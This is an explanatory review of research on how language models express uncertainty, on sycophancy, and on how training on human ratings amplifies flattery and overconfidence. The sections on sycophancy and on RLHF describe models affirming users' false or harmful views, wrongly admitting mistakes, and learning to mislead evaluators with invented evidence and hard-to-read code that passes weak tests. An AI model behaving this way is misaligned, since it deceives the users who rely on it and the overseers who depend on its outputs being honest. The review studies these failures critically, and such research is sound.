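People agree much more on the order of the phrases than on the exact probability each one conveys. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people attached probabilities to 14 expressions, and as a group they gave higher numbers to the more confident ones. Hedges should therefore convey the relative certainty of answers to readers better than they convey exact probabilities.

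That works only if the model uses more confident-sounding hedges for answers that are more likely to be right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the average human interpretation of 115 expressions and used these values to interpret the hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. With GPT-4o on school mathematics, they did worse than chance, so a reader who interpreted its hedges in the usual way would have tended to trust the wrong answers more.

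*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the models used different hedges at very similar levels of internal confidence. When a reader treats "likely" as more certain than "possible", the model may have been almost equally confident in both cases.

One remedy is to rewrite a model's answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) first corrected a model's confidence using questions with known answers, then had a language model rewrite each answer with hedges that matched the corrected confidence. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%. But language models estimated how confident the rewritten answers would sound to readers, so the method still needs a test with human readers, like Steyvers's.

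Replacing words with percentages would not remove all the ambiguity. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, which would make further checking unnecessary.

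In an experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators slightly changed how participants saw a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether its answer was right. Most people who rate an answer don't learn whether it is right, so such indicators probably affect their ratings.

### The same hedge in another language

Readers' interpretations also vary with language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

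The researchers separately had three models answer thousands of multiple-choice questions in each language and recorded how often the strongly worded answers were wrong. They multiplied this error rate by how often people relied on strong wording. The product estimates the share of strongly worded answers that would be both wrong and relied on:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
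| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o: wrong and relied on | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: wrong and relied on | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

The participants never saw the wrong answers, so these are estimates. They are based on the assumption that people would rely on strong wording equally often whether the answer was right or wrong. This is plausible for obscure facts but less so when a reader can recognise a mistake. The estimates also leave out plain statements, which people relied on even more often.

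It is debatable whether people relied on GPT-4o too much. Its strongly worded answers were right 84% to 89% of the time, so relying on them would be reasonable if mistakes did little harm and looking things up was slow. Overreliance on the small Llama model is much clearer. In French, German and Japanese, most of its strongly worded answers were wrong, yet people relied on such wording more than half the time.

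The same bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" more routinely, so readers have good reason to take them as a weaker sign of doubt. Consistent with this custom, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were hedges.

The extra hedges therefore don't necessarily make Japanese readers more cautious. A developer who tested hedges only on English speakers could overestimate how much the hedges reduce reliance on doubtful answers in Japanese.

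## Experiments on agreement, flattery and warmth

An answer's confident tone is the same for every rater, but the same answer can confirm one rater's view and contradict another's.

Careful reading doesn't remove errors caused by a rater's false beliefs, and can make them worse. Someone who misremembers which station first aired *To Serve and Protect* will think the right answer is wrong, and the more closely they check it against their memory, the more reliably they will reject it. If two models both represent the right station as true, but one has learned to repeat users' errors, this rater will choose that model's dishonest answer because they believe it is correct.

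Collecting more votes may not correct for voters' preference for agreement either. On Arena, the voter usually wrote the prompt, so when a prompt contains a false belief, the voter probably holds it. Arena can adjust its scores for response length without knowing anything about the voters, but to adjust for agreement it would need to know what each voter believed.

Agreement can still be a sensible cue that an answer is correct. If a person is 70% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a model that is right 80% of the time independently gives the same answer, the person should become about 90% sure. If the model agrees with whatever users say, its agreement carries no information, and the person should stay at 70%.

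### Early evidence from preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants of the time and found that users could sway their answers. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised arguments and poems more when the user claimed to like or to have written them.

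To find out whether human ratings encouraged this behaviour, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

*p*(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

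Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. αᵢ is the feature's weight, and the logistic function σ turns the total into a probability.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would win at most about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one.

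### Persuasive agreement against correction

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the persuasive answers as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

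The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure overstates any preference for falsehood, because the reward model could have scored the bare corrections lower just for giving no reasons. The reward model usually scored explained corrections above persuasive agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions, defined as those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. The reward model may have shared some of Claude 2's mistakes, so part of the 45% could be factual error rather than a preference for agreement.

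Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared the explained correction with the persuasive agreement in each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so the experiment shows that persuasive falsehoods can fool outsiders, but not how a rater's own view affects the choice. People who held the misconceptions might well have chosen the agreeing answer more often.

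In another test, the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have done so only when no truthful answer was available, about 25% of the time, so the reward model passed over a truthful answer in about half of all cases. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present when it began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

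### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

Agreeing with a user is only a fault if the user's claim needs correcting or qualifying. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in analysing three preference datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each answer challenged or validated the user's claim, and whether the claim was valid. The model's labels matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

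In the table, the gap is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one:

| Gap in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
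| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak. In many pairs, both answers were equally validating. When they differed, people chose the more validating one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from people in five countries. In all three datasets, this preference was stronger for valid factual claims than for contested ones, so some of the preference for agreement is probably a preference for accuracy.

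The results for moral and interpersonal claims are more worrying. Arena's voters favoured validation by 23 points even when the user's claim was invalid, while the paid raters in the other two datasets showed little preference or slightly favoured replies that challenged the user. Arena's voters are real users judging replies to their own messages, so this result would make sense if agreement matters most to the person who holds the view. But it is a single result, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any group with more than 100 comparisons. If this group was close to that minimum, the 23-point figure could easily be off by 13 points. The datasets also differ in instructions, models and topics.

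### Taking the user's side in a conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user's words, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to "I think I did something wrong". The Decoder describes a case in which a user hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

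Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. The models affirmed the user in response to 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the statements about harmful or dishonest acts.

The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points. For general advice, the reported difference was 48%, and a chart in the paper labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%. On that reading, the models affirmed users about 87% of the time, whereas a relative increase of 48% would give only 58%. Both rates exclude replies that took no clear side, and a typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests.

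The human baseline can also be disputed. On the Reddit posts, it is zero by design because the researchers chose posts that the forum had condemned. Maier, Wong and colleagues object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) that being argumentative is the norm on Reddit. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead.

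They also ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one AI-generated reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. These are the estimated effects of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales:

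| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, source label also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

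Willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising, fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. In letters to the other person, participants apologised or admitted fault 75% of the time after the non-sycophantic version and 50% after the sycophantic one. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported only the first and third experiments. The second experiment tested whether it matters if people think a person or an AI wrote the reply. Participants trusted the same text more if they thought a person had written it, but the sycophantic version affected their judgment about equally either way.

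Moral trust rose about as much as performance trust. Participants credited the sycophantic model with integrity although it had only taken their side, and they often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". An article from Stanford (2026) suggests that people may miss sycophancy because models seldom tell users outright that they are right. For example, one user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

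The experiments compared approval only with disapproval, so they can't show whether people reward flattery or punish criticism. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. No one checked what the models would have said about these disputes if asked neutrally. The results therefore show that people trust advice more when it is less critical of them, but not that they prefer a model that says things it represents as false.

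### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

In an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating, a challenging or an ordinary chatbot. Lee (2026) describes the results in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees with them").

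People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed messages. Which chatbot ranks higher in a survey therefore depends on whether people rate how much they liked it or how much they feel they learned from it.

Neither question measures whether the advice was good. People may write at length because they are defending themselves. The experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered only one conversation on one kind of problem. Lee notes that people might come to trust a challenging chatbot more over months of use.

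The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. This makes it less likely that the sycophantic models in Cheng's experiments were unrealistic extremes. The result doesn't show whether people reward validation or dislike being challenged, because the ordinary chatbot probably validated them too.

### Training models to be warmer

A developer might hope to make a model warmer without flattery by changing only its tone, not its facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tried something close to this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They had answers rewritten to show empathy, offer reassurance and sound like a trusted friend, with instructions to "preserve all factual details" and add little length.

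In one experiment, researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to be warmer. According to a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, the warmer models' error rates on tasks with real consequences were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals. The warmer models also affirmed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. They did as well as the originals on standard benchmarks.

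The benchmark scores suggest that the warm models had not simply lost knowledge. They may have kept the right answers but become less likely to contradict users, which would be a failure of honesty. A test like MASK could show whether this happened.

The training also changed more than tone, because the instructions asked the rewriter to validate users' feelings and offer reassurance and encouragement. A model could learn from such examples to avoid unwelcome corrections. In the first of Cheng's experiments, by contrast, the researchers varied the warmth of finished replies separately from whether the replies took the user's side. Warmth had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. Warm wording in a single reply can therefore be harmless even if training a model to be warm causes harm.

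### More trusted, more sycophantic and no more influential

Maier and colleagues compared how much money people chose to donate after live conversations with AI or human advisers. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told people which kind of adviser they had, so the study was not blinded.

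People rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person with an AI adviser would give a higher trust rating than one with a human adviser about 74% of the time. People also rated the AI 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic. The transcripts support this, since 87% of AI advisers affirmed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of human advisers. The human advisers had similar instructions and came from the same pool as the people they advised, so the difference doesn't depend on how Reddit users give advice.

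These ratings suggest that people can notice an adviser agreeing with them and still trust the adviser. They don't show whether people recognised the agreement as sycophancy, because the "sycophancy" questions asked whether the advice matched the person's initial opinion, contradicted it or reassured them that their plan was good. Someone who noticed agreement or reassurance could have concluded that the adviser was right, without suspecting flattery. In both groups, people who saw more agreement also considered the adviser less manipulative, with correlations of about −0.4.

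Agreement may not be the main reason for the trust either. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 65. The AI also shared more facts and gave reasons for its recommendations more often. In Cheng's second experiment, people trusted the same text more when they thought it came from a human. In Maier's study, what the AI wrote apparently outweighed any such preference.

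Despite the gap in trust, the groups gave similar amounts, averaging £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a meaningful effect is still possible because the 95% interval for AI advice compared with no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more.

When the advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90. Because the advice was so similar, people could have followed the adviser they trusted more and still donated about the same amount. A large difference in trust ratings can therefore exist without any visible difference in what people do.

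The AI's suggestions also depended on whether it was advising a user. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In a test of factual honesty, a gap like this between neutral answers and answers to users would count against the model. Here the gap is harder to judge, because how much to give depends partly on the person's values and finances, which a good adviser should take into account.

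### When validation is what the user needs

Many users don't want a verdict. A mental-health specialist quoted in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* says that validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge pain, but becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behaviour. Lee adds that a chatbot may be accurate but cruel if it starts by arguing with someone who needs comfort, and that always disagreeing is as useless as always agreeing.

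A model can comfort a user honestly by validating the user's feelings without endorsing their claims. After a quarrel, "It makes sense that you are hurt" can be true whoever was at fault, but "You did nothing wrong" is dishonest if the model internally represents the user as at fault. A rater who prefers a warm answer to a blunt one could be rewarding either statement, so a study should vary them separately.

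How much agreement is appropriate also depends on what the person uses the model for. In July 2026, *Science* published a letter in which Shaoshuai Meng called sycophancy "not merely a failure mode" but a predictable by-product of training, as quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor and an assistant, often all in one system. Because each role brings different expectations about agreement, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is a perfect comparison.

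People who wanted comfort and people who wanted an outside opinion may both give high ratings to a validating answer, though it served only the first group well. Researchers could ask users before the conversation which they want, and afterwards ask separately whether the model understood them and whether it told them anything they had not wanted to hear. Even then, users who wanted an outside opinion could not easily tell whether they got one. Judging this takes someone who knows the facts of the dispute and has no stake in it, and OpenAI had no such judge for most of the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to its flattering 2025 update of GPT-4o.

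## What happens when models are trained on ratings

OpenAI released its flattering update of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company was concerned about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

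ChatGPT users can rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the reward signal from these ratings had weakened the influence of other reward models.

OpenAI had asked its testers to look at tone and style, without explicitly mentioning sycophancy. Some of them still thought the model seemed slightly "off". But users had responded well to it in A/B tests, so the company released it.

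The A/B tests were a poor check on the thumbs ratings because both recorded users' immediate reactions. Users who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably favor it in an A/B test too. The testers' unease was better evidence, although nobody had quantified it.

Researchers can't tell from one withdrawn update how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To find out, they have to trace a preference from the ratings into the reward model, and then into the trained model.

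### How training enlarges a small preference

A reward model gives every answer a score, *r*. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

As in the Bradley–Terry model, σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of the kinds of answers raters choose.

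The formula used to train the reward model includes only a prompt, two texts and a record of which one the rater picked, and nothing about whether either text is true. Accurate answers get higher scores only if raters tended to choose them, and the same goes for answers with a confident tone. The reward model can then apply what it learned about tone to subjects that no rater judged.

In the earlier television example, the unhedged wrong answer won 56% of the votes against the hedged right answer. A reward model's average loss on those votes is lowest when it scores the wrong answer log(56/44), or about 0.24, higher. A model that learns this gap reproduces the vote split exactly, so the wrong answer's higher score is not a fitting error.

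The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually limit how far it can move from its original behaviour, so that it doesn't sacrifice everything else for reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal solution to this problem:

new probability = original probability × e^(β*r*) / *Z*

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Raters preferred the wrong television answer by only 56% to 44%. If the model originally gives each answer half the time, it gives the wrong one 77% of the time with β at 5, and 92% of the time with β at 10.

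This growth depends on the model being unsure to begin with. If it had originally given the wrong answer only 1% of the time, the same optimisation with β at 10 would raise that to about 10%. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and real answers differ in many ways at once.

Optimisation also amplifies good preferences. If raters favour accurate answers, training makes those answers more common, and a few strong preferences for accuracy can outweigh many weak ones for agreement. Suppose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake wins 55% of the votes against each of nine corrections, but only 5% against a tenth that exposes the mistake clearly. The agreeing answer's log-odds of winning average −0.11, so the reward model scores the corrections higher on average, even though the agreeing answer won nine of the ten comparisons.

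Shapira and colleagues tested which preference prevails in practice, using factual questions on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

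They then generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward model had favoured endorsement, choosing from more replies made the selected one more likely to agree with the user. On the other prompts, which were the majority, it made agreement less likely. In a separate comparison across all the prompts, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

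Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are likely to share any false beliefs in those prompts. The thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from people rating answers to their own prompts, and so do the Arena votes that favoured answers validating even invalid moral claims.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of each reply that agrees. If all agreeing replies had one score and all replies that corrected the user had another, the penalty would equal the difference between the two scores. The model would still be as sycophantic as it was before training. To apply the penalty, developers would need to know which of the users' beliefs were false and detect agreement reliably, even when a reply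 only implies it.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes errors harder for people to spot. In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python programs.

The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, using reward models based on Arena votes for one and on people's judgments of arguments about such stories for the other. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the researchers' evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

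The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, and they did not know whether the output came from before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct judgments. These are the results, before and after training:

| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
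|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so they had not become careless.

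The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's training code. The code cut stories from an average of around 5,000 tokens to about 480. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

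So the model could seldom find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, but training could still reward arguments that sounded good. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text of the story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help.

They also reran the Arena reward version with a newer Llama model that reasoned step by step, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions, so it is unknown whether people would also accept more wrong answers from the model given full stories.

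The 24-point rise in accepted wrong answers is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. It is better evidence of what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the facts, as most raters of the television question can't. The model had learned to argue well for guesses. The results don't show that it was withholding correct answers, because it usually lacked the information needed to determine them.

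### Rewards for sounding sure

Hosking and colleagues had suspected that RLHF made models more assertive, and Leng and colleagues looked for a cause in the reward models. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. The numbers were random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

When two copies of the same answer differed only in the confidence score they stated, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. The models probably did not learn this directly from raters, since preference data seldom contain confidence scores. They may have extended a preference for confident wording to numbers.

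Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In PPO-M, they trained the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In PPO-C, they left the reward model alone and changed the calculation:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − average)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence figure, *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and the average is a running average of recent scores. At a stated confidence of 90%, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8.

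These are the calibration errors (ECE) of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without step-by-step reasoning:

| | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |

Both corrections improved calibration, but so did ordinary PPO, which Leng and colleagues describe as making calibration worse. Across six datasets, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, ordinary PPO lowered the Llama model's ECE in nine of 12 cases.

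Greater accuracy explains much of this. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That would put average confidence at about 98% before training and nearly 100% after it.

On CommonsenseQA, the corrections also did little to improve how well the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.58 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The corrected models mostly stated lower confidence, whether their answers were right or wrong.

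Neither correction requires an answer key, which makes them easier to apply, but both still use the raters' preference as a substitute for correctness. If most raters chose the wrong television station, PPO-M would train the reward model to favour high confidence in that station.

### Does post-training still harm calibration?

The best-known evidence that post-training (training after the initial text-prediction stage) harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. Yona and colleagues cite the report as part of growing evidence that pretrained models represent uncertainty well and that post-training degrades this ability.

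The formula for optimisation suggests why. Suppose a pretrained model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these probabilities roughly match how often such answers are right. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.24 higher, optimisation with β at 10 raises its probability to 94%. The answer is no more likely to be true than before. The new probability combines the model's original uncertainty with the strength of the raters' preference.

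Newer evidence is mixed. In 2026, Xie and colleagues tested five open models and found that their token probabilities tended towards zero or one, as expected under this explanation. But on ConfidenceBench, also from 2026, the stated confidence of several leading models had an ECE below 0.09, so a finished model can describe its uncertainty fairly well even if its token probabilities are unreliable. Neither study compared the same models before and after post-training, so they don't show that post-training has stopped causing poor calibration.

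### Rewarding confidence that matches the results

When an answer key exists, developers can reward a model for stating the right confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, with a method called RLCR that builds the Brier score into training. A reward of this kind can be written as:

reward = *c* − (*p* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the stated confidence. If a model's answers are right 70% of the time, its average score is 0.49 when its stated confidence is 70% and 0.40 when it is 100%.

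Both parts of the reward are necessary. A model rewarded only by the Brier score could get a perfect result by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. If it received only the point for correctness, it would have no reason to state its confidence accurately. With both, a model that is right with probability *q* earns its highest average reward, *q*², by stating *q* as its confidence. It can then earn more only by becoming more accurate.

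Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that tests scored on accuracy alone reward guessing, so replacing human raters with an answer key does not ensure that a model will admit when it doesn't know. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and would guess correctly on 20% of the rest. It scores 76 if it guesses and 70 if it admits that it doesn't know. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests will get models that guess, even if no human rater has preferred a confident tone.

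Subtracting a point for each wrong answer reverses the result. The model that guesses now scores 52 (76 right answers minus 24 wrong ones), while the model that admits ignorance still scores 70. If a wrong answer loses *w* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three, so test designers can specify how sure a model should be before it answers.

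Labelling answers as right or wrong is expensive, but a model may not need many labels to learn calibration. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), researchers first taught models to predict how consistent their own answers to a question would be, which requires no labels. They then corrected these predictions using 1,000 labels. This achieved about 98% of the performance of training with more than 560,000 labels.

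In that study, a component added to the model produced the confidence figure by scoring a question before the model answered it. A reader would benefit only if the chatbot displayed the figure or put it into words. These methods don't apply to a poem or advice about a quarrel, where preference ratings are still needed.

### Training a model to judge its own confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) derive the reward mainly from the model's own answers. They aim for faithful wording, meaning wording that matches the model's uncertainty.

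The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence it writes. It earns most of its reward for scores that match how consistent it is with its other answers to the same question. It earns smaller rewards for format, correctness, and calibration against the facts.

The model must also predict what share of its confidence scores will turn out to be faithful. The quality of this prediction is:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

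If an answer is more faithful than the average for that question, the training algorithm multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. A model that predicts 80% when the actual share is 60% has a *Z* of 0.96, nearly the full bonus. If it predicts 100% when the actual share is 30%, *Z* is 0.51. Another language model then replaces the scores with hedges, choosing from phrases whose perceived confidence people have rated.

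The training raised a small Llama model's average faithfulness score on ten datasets from 0.60 to 0.84, where 1 is perfectly faithful. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the self-predictions reached 0.77. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt designed to make its hedges more faithful.

More faithful confidence did not always predict accuracy better. When Liu and colleagues compared the Llama model's internal confidence with its accuracy, the Brier score was worse after the new training (0.26) than after ordinary reinforcement learning (0.20). For the Qwen3 model of similar size, the score was better after the new training (0.19 against 0.26).

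### Do users want decisive answers?

A company might object that users don't want models to hedge. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that constant hedging slows users down and can look like incompetence, and that users' taste for decisive answers may be part of why models trained with RLHF are so decisive. Kim and colleagues' medical experiment supports the objection, since first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

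Most users may not dislike hedges much, however. In the Arena votes, a tentative hedge lowered an answer's value by 0.10 on average. If a reward model learned that difference, optimisation with β at 10 would still reduce the share of hedged answers from 50% to 27%. Training can therefore produce decisive models from a slight preference, so their decisiveness is weak evidence that users strongly demand it.

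Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark its uncertainty locally, for example by flagging one date or one line of code, and be direct about everything else. They also limit their proposal to factual questions, so it would not add caveats to a story. If an answer contains ten facts and the model is unsure of one, a local hedge adds a few words and shows the user which fact to check.

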